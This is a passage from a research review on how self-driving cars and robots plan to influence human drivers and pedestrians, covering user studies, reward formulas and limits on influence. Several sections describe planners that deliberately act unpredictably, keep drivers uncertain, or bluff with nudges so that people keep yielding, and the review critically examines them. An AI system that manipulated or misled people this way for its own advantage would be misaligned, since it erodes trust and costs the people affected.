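| Effect | Feeling of safety, reported with buttons on the steering wheel | Safe less often, unsafe more often |
| Perception | Questionnaire | Several people described it as unpredictable or aggressive |

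When participants drove on the highway, they stayed ahead of the self-driving car about as often as they stayed ahead of a human driver. When they merged from the ramp, they went in front at different rates with the two (p = 0.024). On the usual measures, the planner therefore did almost as well as a human driver. But with only 14 collisions in total, the study was too small to rule out a real increase in crashes.

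The other measures show a problem that those figures don't capture, which is that drivers had trouble telling what the self-driving car would do, even though they watched it for longer. One participant complained that the green car, which was self-driving, "didn't know what he wanted to do." The planner assumes that drivers can foresee its plan.

The study doesn't show that the driver model caused this. Scarì and colleagues didn't test a self-driving car without such a model, and abrupt acceleration or the retuned weights could also have made the car seem erratic. The simulator had no mirrors, so people had to turn their heads to see the other car, and the headsets were tiring. Most participants were students or researchers at a technical university, and the question about colors may have led some of them to remember differences.

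Thirteen of the 20 participants said that cars of different colors behaved differently. When asked how they had responded, seven said they had been more cautious, for example by keeping a larger distance or letting the other car go ahead. Five took the initiative instead, by speeding up or overtaking. A planner that used one reward function for everyone would predict the same reaction from both groups and be wrong about one of them.

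## What happens when the same person meets the robot repeatedly

A commuter may meet the same self-driving car at the same merge every morning. The leader-follower planner treats each meeting as the first. LILI and RILI learn from earlier encounters, but neither predicts how the robot's own actions will change the rules by which a person reacts. None of these methods plans for a driver who yields on Monday but discovers by Friday that the car backs off when nobody makes room.

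### Drivers learn to pass the car

*Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) tested how well the leader-follower planner keeps its influence. Forty-five people took part online and ten drove in a simulator. Each person met the robot car 36 times, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The online participants watched an animation of the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or pass. The simulator participants used a steering wheel and pedals, and the researchers measured their lane progress, how far they got before the encounter ended.

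At each moment, the robot car's reward was

−(person's speed) − 10 if the cars collide

The planner assumed that people wanted to go fast and stay on the road, with a penalty of 100 for a collision. Participants saw a running score based on the same goals. The car scored higher when the person scored lower, except that both lost points in a crash. Sagheb and colleagues say the car aims to keep drivers below the speed limit, but its scoring formula contains no speed limit, so a driver who stopped would earn the car more than one who drove at a legal speed. The study tests how long a car can keep influencing people, but not whether both sides benefit.

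People yielded less as they gained experience. These are the comparisons between the first and last encounters:

| Setting | Online: more people passed | In person: lane progress rose |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Z = −5.798, p < .001 | t(29) = −5.952, p < .001 |
| Highway | Z = −4.583, p < .001 | t(9) = −2.4, p < .05 |
| Intersection | Z = −3.838, p < .001 | t(9) = −3.1, p < .05 |
| Roundabout | Z = −1.155, p = .248 (not significant) | t(9) = −5.6, p < .001 |

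Few online participants yielded at the roundabout even at first, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way, so the car had little influence to lose there. In the simulator, the clearest rise was at the roundabout. Drivers with pedals can slow down slightly, which a choice between yielding and passing doesn't capture.

The participants had practiced on roads without robot cars until they reached expert scores, so better handling of the simulator probably doesn't explain the rise. But nobody drove alongside a comparison car that wasn't trying to slow them down, so some of the rise may come from practice at getting past any car.

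People learn to exploit a cautious car too. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019), people played 20 rounds of an online game in which they met a self-driving car at a one-lane bridge. They earned more money by crossing sooner. The vehicle that started closer had the right of way, but a person who started farther away could drive onto the bridge anyway, and the cautious car would back off. Of the 18 people who met this car, 16 took its turn at least once, and all 16 did it again. One explained that "the other car was completely submissive."

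Something similar may be happening on public roads. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cases of drivers cutting in ahead of a Waymo car with 3,172 cases of drivers cutting in ahead of nearby human-driven vehicles. The median gap was 7.58 meters ahead of the Waymo cars and 9.57 meters ahead of the others. The difference remained when the researchers compared only cases with similar speeds (7.51 and 9.25 meters). They suggest that some drivers take advantage of a car that won't contest the gap, or that drivers correctly judge the risk to be lower because the car brakes reliably.

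The recordings last about nine seconds each and don't follow a driver from one day to the next, so they can't show that anyone learned this from experience. The shorter gaps were also less dangerous than their length suggests, because in 91 percent of the Waymo cases the driver cutting in was going at least as fast as the Waymo car, so the gap wasn't shrinking at that moment. Gaps under 5 meters were rarer ahead of the Waymo cars than ahead of human drivers (9.1 percent of cases compared with 14.4 percent).

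### Making the robot harder to predict

Sagheb and colleagues conclude that the car in their study lost its influence because people learned to anticipate it. They propose making the car harder to predict, so that people have to be careful and keep yielding. Their yielding keeps them predictable to the car. Designers of legible motion, by contrast, try to make a robot's intentions easy to read.

The researchers propose three ways to do this. The simplest adds random noise to the car's steering and acceleration:

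action = planned action + ε

where ε is a random value from a normal distribution centered on zero. A random swerve could cause a crash, so the planner restricts the noise to values that will probably keep the car's reward above a set threshold.

Another way is to reward the car for driving differently each time. The planner adds λ × *H*(path) to the car's total reward, where *H* is entropy and λ sets how heavily variety counts. Computing this entropy exactly takes too long, so the planner instead uses the logarithm of the distance between the new path and the most similar earlier one. Doubling that distance adds about 0.69λ to the reward, whether the paths were 1 meter or 10 meters apart.

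The last version, called belief entropy, makes people unsure of what the car wants. It models a person who doesn't know how the car weighs coordination with others, such as whether it really wants to avoid a collision. After each encounter, the person updates a belief *b* over the possibilities:

new *b* ∝ old *b* × e^(reward the car would have earned under that possibility)

The planner then adds λ × *H*(new *b*) to the car's reward, so the car gains by leaving the person uncertain.

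Suppose a driver thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the car is careful and a 20 percent chance that it is reckless. Giving way would earn a careful car 1 point more than a reckless one, and pressing on would earn it 1 point less. If the car gives way, the driver becomes 92 percent sure that it is careful, and the entropy of the belief is 0.42 bits. If the car presses on, the driver is only 60 percent sure, and the entropy is 0.97 bits. Pressing on is therefore worth an extra 0.56λ. Once the driver leans toward thinking the car is reckless, the entropy term makes giving way worth more, so the car ends up alternating between giving way and pressing on.

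Sagheb and colleagues write that robots may "mislead" people by acting unpredictably, in order to keep influencing them. Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, object that this can be criticized as "a form of strategic dishonesty."

The researchers first tried the controllers on a simulated highway with five types of simulated driver, for 100 encounters each. The belief-entropy controller held every type back significantly more than the original planner or added noise did. Two types imitated the people in the earlier simulator study, one based on their first four encounters and the other on their last four, and a third chose the best response to the car. None of these three learns from one encounter to the next, so lasting uncertainty can't explain why the belief-entropy controller slowed them. Part of its advantage probably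 came from driving more forcefully.

### Crossing paths with a drone

Sagheb and colleagues then tested belief entropy on 11 people who walked back and forth across a room, fetching blocks to build a tower. Each time a person set off, a drone flew across their path. The drone's reward was its own forward speed, with a penalty for collisions, so in this study slowing the person earned no reward in itself. If the person insisted on going first, the drone had to reverse.

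Each participant met each of two drones 25 times. The drone with the original leader-follower planner always gave way when the person came within a fixed distance. The belief-entropy drone switched at random between a smaller distance, which made it aggressive, and a larger one, which made it defensive.

The original drone spent significantly more time reversing (t(327) = 13.02, p < .001). The study had only 11 people, so the test must have counted each encounter separately, which makes it weaker evidence about people in general. Time spent reversing is also an indirect measure of the drone's influence on people, because a drone that waits until someone is very close before giving way will reverse less even if nobody changes their behavior.

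The study provides little evidence that influence declined. The original drone reversed for longer in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, but the difference was not significant (p = .09). The belief-entropy drone kept its right of way more consistently over 25 encounters.

### Modeling people who change how they react

Deliberate unpredictability treats the symptom, in that it stops people from learning much about the robot. The framework that Sagheb and colleagues published in 2025 instead has the robot predict how people will learn. It divides the situation into three parts:

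- *s*, the positions and speeds of the person and the robot, which the robot can measure;
- *z*, the person's current strategy, such as defensive or aggressive driving;
- φ, the rules by which the person changes strategy, such as "slow down if the car merges."

If *a* is the robot's action and *h* is the person's, the hidden parts change as follows:

new *z* = *f*(*s*, *a*, *h*, *z*, φ)

new φ = *k*(*s*, *a*, *h*, φ)

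With only the first equation, a driver could switch between defensive and aggressive driving, but always for the same reasons. The second equation allows those reasons to change, so a driver who used to slow down for a merging car may start speeding up to block it after several encounters.

The robot can measure *s* but not *z* or φ, so the researchers describe the problem as a mixed-observability Markov decision process (MOMDP), a POMDP in which only part of the situation is hidden. The robot keeps a belief about the person's strategy and rules, and chooses actions based on their effect over the whole series of encounters. It may give up a merge in one encounter if pressing in would teach the driver to resist later.

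Earlier methods turn out to be simplifications of this problem:

| Method | What it assumes about strategy (*z*) | What it assumes about rules (φ) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader-follower planner | The person sees the robot's coming actions and responds to them | Leaves them out |
| LILI and its successors | The robot will know it at the next step | The robot's actions don't change them |
| Belief entropy | The robot will know it two steps from now | They depend on what the person thinks the robot wants |

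A robot that assumes it will know everything at the next step has no reason to probe. The belief-entropy robot looks one step further, so it has a reason to consider what the person will believe after the current encounter. The 2025 paper therefore presents the drone study again, with the same 11 people, as a test of this "one-step" approximation.

The researchers compared the full framework with the leader-follower planner on a simulated highway, where the robot car again tried to slow the other driver. The simulated driver started out cautious and responded to the car. If the car had merged in front in more than three of the last six encounters, the driver became assertive and expected the car to respond instead. A crash made the driver cautious again. A car that merged in front every second time would do so in only three of any six encounters, so it could have kept the driver cautious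 indefinitely.

Over 100 encounters, the framework's car held the driver back more and had fewer collisions than the leader-follower car (both p < .001). It had an advantage because its model already included the possibility that drivers would switch between these two roles, so the only thing it had to learn was when they would switch. Real drivers may change in ways that designers have not included in the model.

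Twenty people then drove in a simulator alongside three versions of the robot car, 60 times each, half on a highway and half at an intersection. The first version used the leader-follower planner, the second added noise to it, and the third used an approximate solution of the full framework. All three influenced people at first. By the end, participants had learned to get around the first two, but the third still slowed them on the highway and crossed ahead of them at the intersection. In both places, they made significantly less lane progress with the third version than with either of the others (p < .001).

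Noise alone didn't preserve the car's influence. Participants rated the framework's car as harder to predict than both the noisy car (p < .001) and the original one (p < .05), and they said they changed their driving more in response to it than to the original. The noisy car may have been easier to predict because small random movements don't hide a plan that stays the same. So planning for people who learn made the car harder to predict, even though the planner's reward has no term for unpredictability.

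It had fewer collisions than the other two cars at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy car on the highway (p = .87). The researchers suggest that people have clearer expectations about who goes first at an intersection, while on the highway they weaved between lanes to get past. The robot's reward was again the negative of the person's speed, so its greater success meant participants lost more points.

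The framework also takes a lot of computation. With several people nearby, the robot needs a separate *z* and φ for each, and the set of possible beliefs quickly becomes too large to search. Sagheb and colleagues leave influence over several people as an open question.

### Weighing influence against trust

None of these controllers accounts for how unpredictability affects people's trust in the robot. BAIT, a controller Mun and colleagues built for repeated merges, includes both influence and trust in its planning. In each merge, the robot car starts ahead of a driver in the next lane and has to move over in front of them.

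BAIT keeps the two-part model of the driver but defines φ more specifically, as the driver's belief about the car, from 0 (it will insist) to 1 (it will give way). The strategy *z* is the weight the driver currently puts on making progress compared with staying safe. This weight rises when the driver thinks the car will give way and falls when the driver thinks it will insist.

The driver's strategy changes faster than their belief about the car. When the planner looks ahead, the strategy moves half of the remaining distance toward its new target at each step, while the belief moves a quarter of the way toward what the car's latest movements suggest. After three steps with fixed targets, the strategy has covered 88 percent of the distance and the belief 58 percent. So a driver may brake immediately when the car pushes in, yet still think of it as a car that usually gives way.

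The car has to infer both the driver's belief about the car and the driver's strategy from how the driver behaves. It keeps 20 guesses about the belief and, for each one, 50 guesses about the strategy, then gives more weight to those that best explain the driver's actions. The same braking could come from a driver who thinks the car is assertive or from one who is careful. The car therefore also uses the gap between the two vehicles and how fast it is closing, on the grounds that a car that has just merged aggressively will seem assertive to the driver.

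The planner then scores each possible plan by the belief it would produce:

cost = β × influence cost + (1 − β) × trust cost

where β is a weight between 0 (only trust matters) and 1 (only influence matters). The two costs are

influence cost = 0.8 × (1 − *H*)² + 0.2 × φ²

trust cost = 0.9 × *H*² + 0.1 × (1 − φ)²

*H* is the entropy of the driver's belief in bits. Some values show what each cost favors:

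| Driver's belief that the car will give way (φ) | Entropy | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

A car designed only for influence would keep the driver unsure, while one designed only for trust would make the driver confident that it will give way. "Trust" in this formula stands for transparency, and the researchers assessed people's actual trust in the car only by asking them.

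The planner keeps merging and collision avoidance out of this trade-off. For each candidate plan, it estimates the average cost of the driving task and adds one standard deviation. If the result exceeds 2.5, it adds a penalty of a billion, which in effect rules the plan out. A plan with an average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4 passes at 2.4, but one with an average of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.9 fails at 2.7 because its outcome is less certain. If the costs follow a normal distribution, the average plus one standard deviation equals the average of the worst 38 percent of outcomes. Chakravarty and colleagues looked at the worst 5 percent. The rule depends on the driver model, so it can't exclude a crash that the model fails to predict.

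The adaptive version of BAIT starts each encounter with β at either 0 or 1, rather than blending influence and trust within an encounter. It chooses influence if fewer than 60 percent of its last five merges succeeded or if it estimates φ to be above 0.7, and otherwise returns to trust.

### Does uncertainty keep drivers yielding?

Mun and colleagues first ran 30 simulations of 20 merges each. The simulated driver's lane progress averaged 1,957.66 with the transparent car, which had β fixed at 0, and 1,533.74 with pure influence, or 22 percent less. Average progress with the adaptive car was between the two.

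The researchers then asked whether the driver yielded because the car seemed assertive or because it was hard to read. They built a variant that tried to make the driver certain the car would insist. The driver's lane progress was 1,962.64, almost the same as with the transparent car that gave way. They conclude that the car's unpredictability kept the driver yielding, regardless of whether the driver leaned toward expecting it to insist or to give way.

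This result depends heavily on how the researchers programmed the simulated driver. When the entropy of the driver's belief rose above 0.75, the driver became more cautious. When it stayed below 0.70 for long enough, the driver became aggressive, even if the driver believed the car wouldn't give way. A real driver who was sure of that would have a good reason to brake.

The variant may also have failed to convince the driver. With the trust controller's weights, its penalty would be 0.1 when the driver is certain the car will give way, 0 when the driver is certain it will insist, and 0.93 when the driver is halfway between the two. To change a confident driver's mind, the car would first have to make the driver unsure, which the formula penalizes heavily. The simulation is therefore consistent with the idea that uncertainty keeps people yielding, but provides little independent support for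 it.

### Thirty drivers and three controllers

In a driving simulator, 30 people then completed 20 merges with each of three BAIT controllers. They made the most lane progress with the transparent car, and this increased as they learned that it would give way. The adaptive car held them back significantly more than the transparent one did (p < 0.01), and about as much as pure influence did (p = 0.811 for the difference). They rated each car on a seven-point scale:

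| Median rating | Transparent | Pure influence | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust that the car would behave safely | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Comfort | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Feeling tense or uneasy | 3 | 5 | 5 |

People trusted the adaptive car significantly more than the pure-influence car (p = 0.0128), but their trust rating of 3 was below the middle of the scale. They felt as tense with it as with the pure-influence car, and found it harder to anticipate than the transparent car (median 4 compared with 6, p = 0.003). Switching between the two modes recovered some of the trust lost under pure influence without measurably reducing the car's influence, but most people still didn't trust the car to behave safely.

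The study doesn't show whether people disliked the pure-influence car because it was hard to predict or because it pushed in, since the transparent car was easy to predict and also gave way. Testing a car that pushed in predictably would separate the two explanations, but the researchers tried that variant only in simulation.

The adaptive controller, BAIT, also ran on a small electric vehicle, which merged ahead of a human driver in ten repeated encounters. This shows that BAIT is fast enough for a real vehicle, taking about 0.11 seconds per planning step. The test did not compare it with any other controller.

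### Staying influential without hiding the plan

People don't always take advantage of a car they can predict. In the one-lane bridge experiment, Cooper and colleagues had a separate group of 37 people meet a car that retaliated openly. The car followed the right-of-way rules until someone pushed in. It then honked at them, and in the next round it blocked the bridge while honking. If the person followed the rules after that, the car went back to following them too.

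To plan the retaliation, the researchers adapted the leader-follower game. The car chooses the plan that earns it the most money while keeping the person from earning more than a set limit, however they respond. Without a limit, the car does best by taking the bridge first every time, whoever has the right of way. When the limit is 2 cents out of a possible 13, the car drives onto the bridge and waits there for about 18 seconds before it finishes crossing.

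Of the 31 people who pushed in at least once with the retaliating car, 14 never did it again, while everyone who pushed in with the cautious car repeated it (p = 0.0016). The horn may have contributed to the effect. Most people considered both cars fair (85 percent for the retaliating car and 91 percent for the cautious one, not a significant difference). On a real road, a car that blocked a bridge to discipline one driver would also delay everyone behind it.

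The results differ from those of the BAIT simulation, where an openly assertive car had no more influence than one that gave way. At the bridge, real people could see what pushing in would lead to, and it lost them money. A predictable car may therefore keep its influence if people expect that taking advantage of it won't benefit them.

Peng and colleagues propose a public rule for when the car nudges forward. In their example, a car and a driver reach an intersection together, and the driver initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the car will go. The driver drives straight in if they think that chance is below 40 percent, and otherwise enters only if the way is clear. The driver knows that the car always nudges forward when it plans to go, and also does so in 22 percent of the cases where it plans to stop.

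After seeing a nudge, a driver who trusted the rule completely would put the probability that the car will go at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.22 × 0.8), or about 53 percent. The simulated driver has a trust level of 0.6, so the driver's belief moves 60 percent of the way from 20 to 53 percent, reaching 40 percent. That is just enough to make the driver wait for a clear road. In simulation, drivers waited at 38 percent of crossings, with no collisions. When the planner wrongly assumed complete trust, its nudges were too small to persuade the drivers, and 20 percent of crossings ended in a collision.

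The car's rule is disclosed, but almost half of its nudges are bluffs, in which it nudges and then waits. Someone who meets the car every day will see this happen. The simulated drivers' trust stayed at 0.6 however often the car bluffed. Under the researchers' formula, no nudge could persuade a driver to wait if trust fell below 0.25.

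## Limits that designers place on influence

A planner that can predict how a driver will react will pressure that driver whenever doing so raises the planner's score, so its designers have to set the limits. Some designers subtract the driver's losses from that score. Others rule out maneuvers that the car couldn't safely abandon, or restrict the signals it may send.

### Charging the car for inconvenience

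*Courteous Autonomous Cars* changes what the car optimizes. The paper works with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and adds a courtesy term to the car's own cost:

total cost = car's own cost + λ × max(0, driver's cost − driver's cost in the alternative)

λ sets how heavily inconvenience counts. The alternative is a comparison case, and the researchers tried three: the car isn't on the road at all, the car does whatever helps the driver most, or the car carries on as before.

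Subtracting the alternative means the car is penalized only for inconvenience it causes. Otherwise, a driver stuck behind a truck would add to the car's penalty even if the car stayed well away. The car also gets no reward for leaving the driver better off than in the alternative. The researchers base this choice on evidence that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

In simulations, a car without the courtesy term merged just ahead of a driver, who had to brake. As the term's weight, λ, rose, the car left a larger gap, until the driver could keep going at the same speed. When the driver was going slightly faster, a car with the term merged behind instead. At an intersection, it waited in the middle and turned left once the driver had passed.

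The choice of alternative can decide who goes first. Suppose a driver wants to turn right onto a road where the robot car is approaching from the left. If the alternative is that the car carries on as before, the driver would have had to slow down anyway, so the car incurs no penalty for going first and does so. With either of the other alternatives, the car slows down and lets the driver turn.

Using "carrying on as before" as the baseline also leaves a loophole. Once a car has started drifting into a lane, carrying on means drifting further, so finishing the merge may add little or nothing to its penalty.

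The courtesy term covers only one driver. In another simulation, an obstacle blocked the robot car's lane while a driver approached in the opposite lane. With a high enough λ, the robot car backed up to stop the car behind it from pulling out in front of the approaching driver. This was courteous to the approaching driver at the expense of the one behind. The researchers concede that the maneuver may not be practical on real roads.

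### The merge with courtesy included

The earlier merge example, with encroachment *r* and driver's speed *h*, shows how sensitive the result can be to λ. The driver's best response was *h* = 30 − 10*r*. Putting this into the driver's reward function gives a loss of 600*r* − 100*r*² compared with the robot car staying in its lane. If the car pays λ times that loss, it maximizes

−25 + 100*r* − 125*r*² − λ(600*r* − 100*r*²)

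which is highest at *r* = (50 − 300λ) / (125 − 100λ), or at zero once λ reaches 1/6.

| λ | Encroachment | Driver's speed | Driver's loss | Car's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 26.0 | 224 | −5.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 27.1 | 166 | −6.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 28.3 | 101 | −11.4 |
| 1/6 or more | 0 | 30.0 | 0 | −25.0 |

At λ = 0.1, the driver loses less than half as much as before, and the car still gets some of the benefit of moving over. At λ = 1/6 and above, the car stays in its lane, as it would if its planner ignored the driver's reaction. A large enough courtesy term can therefore bring back the frozen robot problem, even though the planner predicts that the driver would yield.

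The weight also doesn't cap the driver's loss. If a passenger is in a hurry and the car's own reward function counts ten times as much, λ = 0.1 has the effect of λ = 0.01, and encroachment returns to 0.38.

### How selfish should a car be?

Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, tested different weights with people. Their planner maximizes a joint reward:

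α × car's reward + (1 − α) × driver's reward

They call α the selfishness factor. At α = 1 only the car's goal counts, and at α = 0 only the driver's does.

The researchers recruited 21 people and kept the 19 who had driver's licenses. Each person saw the road from above and drove with a keyboard. Their car and the robot car started side by side and had to swap lanes within 100 or 200 meters. The researchers recorded 325 trials with six values of α, and counted how often each car failed to reach its lane:

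| α | Person failed | Robot car failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 52.2% |
| 0.2 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 0.4 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.6 | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.8 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 6.7% |

Both did best at α = 0.6. People also merged significantly sooner at 0.6 than at 1 (p < 0.05). But each value had only about 54 trials, so the difference between 2.1 and 6.7 percent amounts to two or three failed merges.

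The completely selfless car did worst, both for itself and for the people it was supposed to help. Its planner gave weight only to the person's lane change, so it didn't favor either lane for the car itself, and the car seemed to steer at random. People rated it the least considerate of the six cars, although among the other five, they found the more selfish ones less considerate. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people call a driver considerate only if the driver's behavior makes sense to them.

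The study doesn't show that consideration alone made the merges quicker, because α also changes how the planner predicts the person. The planner looks for the pair of plans with the highest joint reward, then treats the person's half as a forecast. At α = 1, it therefore assumes the person is trying to get the robot car into its lane. Bansal and colleagues think this mistake is probably why the selfish car did worse even by its own standard. To measure the effect of consideration, they would have had to change the weights in the car's goal but keep the same prediction.

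### Social value orientation

Psychologists have a measure for how people divide rewards between themselves and someone else, called social value orientation. It takes the form of an angle φ, and Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, use it for both human drivers and self-driving cars:

total reward = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward

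| Orientation | φ | Weight on own reward | Weight on other's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 90° | 0 | 1 |
| Prosocial | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Egoistic | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| Competitive | −45° | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The car estimates another driver's angle by predicting a path for each possible value and comparing it with what the driver does. The researchers tested this on 92 merges recorded on a US highway. Compared with a model without interaction, treating every driver as egoistic reduced the prediction error by about 5 percent, giving each driver the best fixed angle reduced it by 18 percent, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25 percent.

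In the merging experiment by Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, merging drivers seemed more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of. That may partly reflect the drivers' positions and speeds, which largely decided who went first.

The angle limits influence only if designers give the car itself a considerate one. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a cooperative car could be prosocial, but also that the user could set the angle or the car could become more competitive when merging. The improvement in prediction doesn't show which option would be best for other drivers.

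In the merge example, φ and α lead to the same trade-off as λ, with λ equal to tan φ or (1 − α) / α. The car therefore stops encroaching when φ reaches about 9.5 degrees or α falls to about 0.86. A prosocial car would stay in its lane, while a competitive car, which counts the driver's loss as a gain, would move over completely.

### Who sets the weight?

Designers can limit a car's influence on other drivers by having it copy how people drive. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* fits cost functions with and without a courtesy term to 100 lane changes recorded on a California highway, then tests them on another 53. The version with the courtesy term came closer to the paths people drove and left more room for the driver behind.

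The same researchers warn that matching human drivers may not be the right goal for a car. They suggest designers could make cars more courteous than people, particularly when nobody is on board. They also say λ is hard to set.

Bansal and colleagues would let riders choose how considerate their car is, since someone who normally prefers a considerate car may want a pushier one when short of time. That gives the choice to the person who gains from the merge and no say to the driver who has to brake. BAIT, the controller for repeated merges, does take that driver into account, but only in terms of trust, and its designers decide when influence takes priority.

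Another difficulty is that λ compares two scores with no common unit. Doubling every number in the driver's reward function would leave the driver's best response unchanged but double the loss, so the car would stop encroaching at λ = 1/12 instead of 1/6.

When the reward function is learned from recordings of a driver, its scale depends on how consistently the driver picks the better option. An erratic driver's rewards come out smaller than a consistent driver's, so the same weight λ protects the erratic driver less, although there is no evidence that this driver minds delays less.

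All three weights also depend on an accurate model of what drivers care about. If the model includes delay and collisions but not the stress of a car closing in from the side, the car incurs no penalty for causing that stress.

### Pressing only where a safe retreat exists

Unlike a weight, a safety constraint holds no matter how much the car would benefit from breaking it. The risk limit used by Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu is one example. In *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024) let a robot influence a person to any degree, provided it could still avoid a collision if the person didn't cooperate.

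A reach-avoid game has two players. The robot tries to reach a target without entering a failure state, such as a collision, and an imaginary opponent in the person's place tries to prevent this. Let *s* be the current situation, *a* the robot's next action and *h* the person's. The function *f*(*s*) is positive in a failure state, and *l*(*s*) is zero or less once the robot has reached its target. The value of a situation is then

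*V*(*s*) = max{ *f*(*s*), min{ *l*(*s*), min over *a* of max over *h* of *V*(next *s*) } }

The robot picks *a* to make the next value as low as possible, and the opponent picks *h* to make it as high as possible. The outer "max" makes the value positive whenever the robot is in a failure state, even if it has also reached its target. If *V*(*s*) is zero or less, the robot can reach its target safely against anything the opponent is allowed to do.

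If the opponent can do anything physically possible, the robot becomes very cautious. Pandya and colleagues therefore restrict the opponent to actions that a prediction model rates as reasonably likely, given the robot's plan. The robot also accounts for how its belief about the person will change as it watches them, so it can plan to try influencing them and back off if they resist.

The earlier example of a car that moves in 12 meters ahead of a driver going 4 meters per second faster shows why the restriction matters. The car needed 2.5 seconds to get out again, which was enough because the driver held a steady speed. The driver might accelerate instead:

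| Driver's acceleration | Distance closed in 2.5 seconds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | 10.0 m | The car gets out |
| 0.5 m/s² | 11.6 m | The car just gets out |
| 1 m/s² | 13.1 m | Collision |
| 3 m/s² | 19.4 m | Collision |

A planner that allows for a driver accelerating at 3 meters per second squared would never move in. If the prediction model assigns a low probability to any acceleration above 0.5, the constraint permits the attempt, and it protects drivers who accelerate at 0.5 or less but not one who accelerates at 1.

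### Four objects on a table

Pandya and colleagues tested their method, SLIDE, with two simulated arms, one for a robot and one for a person, reaching for two mugs and two bottles. The simulated person always wanted a different type of object from the robot's, and changed targets when it inferred that the robot was probably reaching for the same type. The robot could therefore clear its own path by reaching for a bottle, which would send the person toward a mug.

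These are the results of 1,000 trials with each method:

| Robot's method | Collisions | Reached an object | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Hand-tuned safety rule | 19.1% | 52.3% | 8.9 s |
| Reach-avoid game, unrestricted opponent | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Reach-avoid game, prediction ignores the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

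SLIDE was about a quarter faster than the other two reach-avoid methods. It had 19 collisions, compared with 14 for the method that planned against an unrestricted opponent, a difference that could be due to chance. The time saved came from SLIDE's prediction model, which left the imaginary opponent with an average of about 40 percent of the physically possible range of actions. A model that ignored the robot's plan left more than 60 percent.

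In theory, a robot that starts in a safe situation and assumes the worst should never collide. The 1.4 percent collision rate shows that the computed solution is only approximate. Describing both arms and the robot's belief takes 39 numbers, too many to solve the game exactly, so SLIDE uses neural networks to learn an approximation, which took 61 hours of training. Pandya and colleagues say that stronger safety assurances would require checking the learned solution afterward.

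The researchers then changed how the simulated person behaved, without retraining the robot. A stubborn person, who never changed objects, caused collisions in 1.8 percent of trials, about the same as before. In one of these trials, the robot tried to make the person switch, then stopped after a few steps and reached for another object. The prediction model had not been trained on stubborn people, but most of this person's actions seem to have been among those it treated as likely.

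The collision rate doubled to 3.8 percent when a person always reached for the object the robot seemed to target, because the model had learned to predict the opposite. Pandya and colleagues suggest that a robot could return to worst-case planning when its predictions start to fail. This would help only if the robot detected the failure while it still had time to retreat.

SLIDE protects people from collisions but not from losing what they wanted. In one trial, a simulated person reaching for a bottle switched to a mug because the robot was going for the bottle. This counts as a success under the method. Similarly, a self-driving car whose constraint covers only collisions can take a driver's place in traffic at every merge without violating it.

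### An honest rule for bluffing

The public nudging rule from Peng and colleagues limits how a car may mislead drivers. The rule comes from Bayesian persuasion, a method in economics. In the standard example, a prosecutor wants a conviction, and 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor commits to an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. A flagged defendant therefore has a 50 percent chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge convicts 60 percent of defendants, despite knowing exactly how the investigation works.

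The car's designers likewise fix the rule before the car has determined whether it will go or stop, so the car can't choose to deceive a particular driver when that would be useful. The rule still allows the car to bluff in a fixed share of cases.

The payoffs in the model show what the bluffs do to drivers. A driver who heads straight in scores 1 if the car stops and −3 if it goes. A driver who waits for a clear road scores 0 if the car goes and −1 if it stops. If the car goes 20 percent of the time, three possible rules give these averages:

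| Car's rule | Driver waits | Driver's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Never nudge | 0% | 0.20 |
| Nudge only before going | 20% | 0.80 |
| Also nudge before 22 percent of stops | 37.5% | 0.45 |

Drivers do better with the bluffing rule than with no signal, but much better with a car that never bluffs. In this model, the rule without bluffs prevents every collision because drivers wait whenever the car is about to go. Bluffing only adds waits when the car isn't about to go. It benefits the car because the reward function gives the car a point whenever a driver waits, whether or not the wait was necessary.

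Peng and colleagues count the extra waiting as safer driving. That would be reasonable if waiting also protected drivers from dangers the model leaves out, such as a cyclist hidden behind the car.

The rule is transparent only to drivers who know it, and few people would study the signaling rule of every car they meet. The researchers therefore choose a nudge length that leads drivers who rely on intuition to the same conclusion as drivers who know the rule. In their example, the best length is 1.64 units. The method assumes that people take a longer nudge as a stronger sign that the car will go, an assumption the researchers haven't tested with human drivers.

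### Clear signals can feel aggressive

A car can avoid bluffing altogether by making its real intention obvious. Lee, Britten and colleagues (2023), in *Coming In!*, compared ways for a car to ask to change lanes in dense traffic. Fourteen people wore virtual-reality headsets and sat in a car moving at 12 meters per second, 20 meters behind the vehicle ahead. They didn't drive, but could press a button to let another car in:

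| Signal | People who let the car in |
|---|---|
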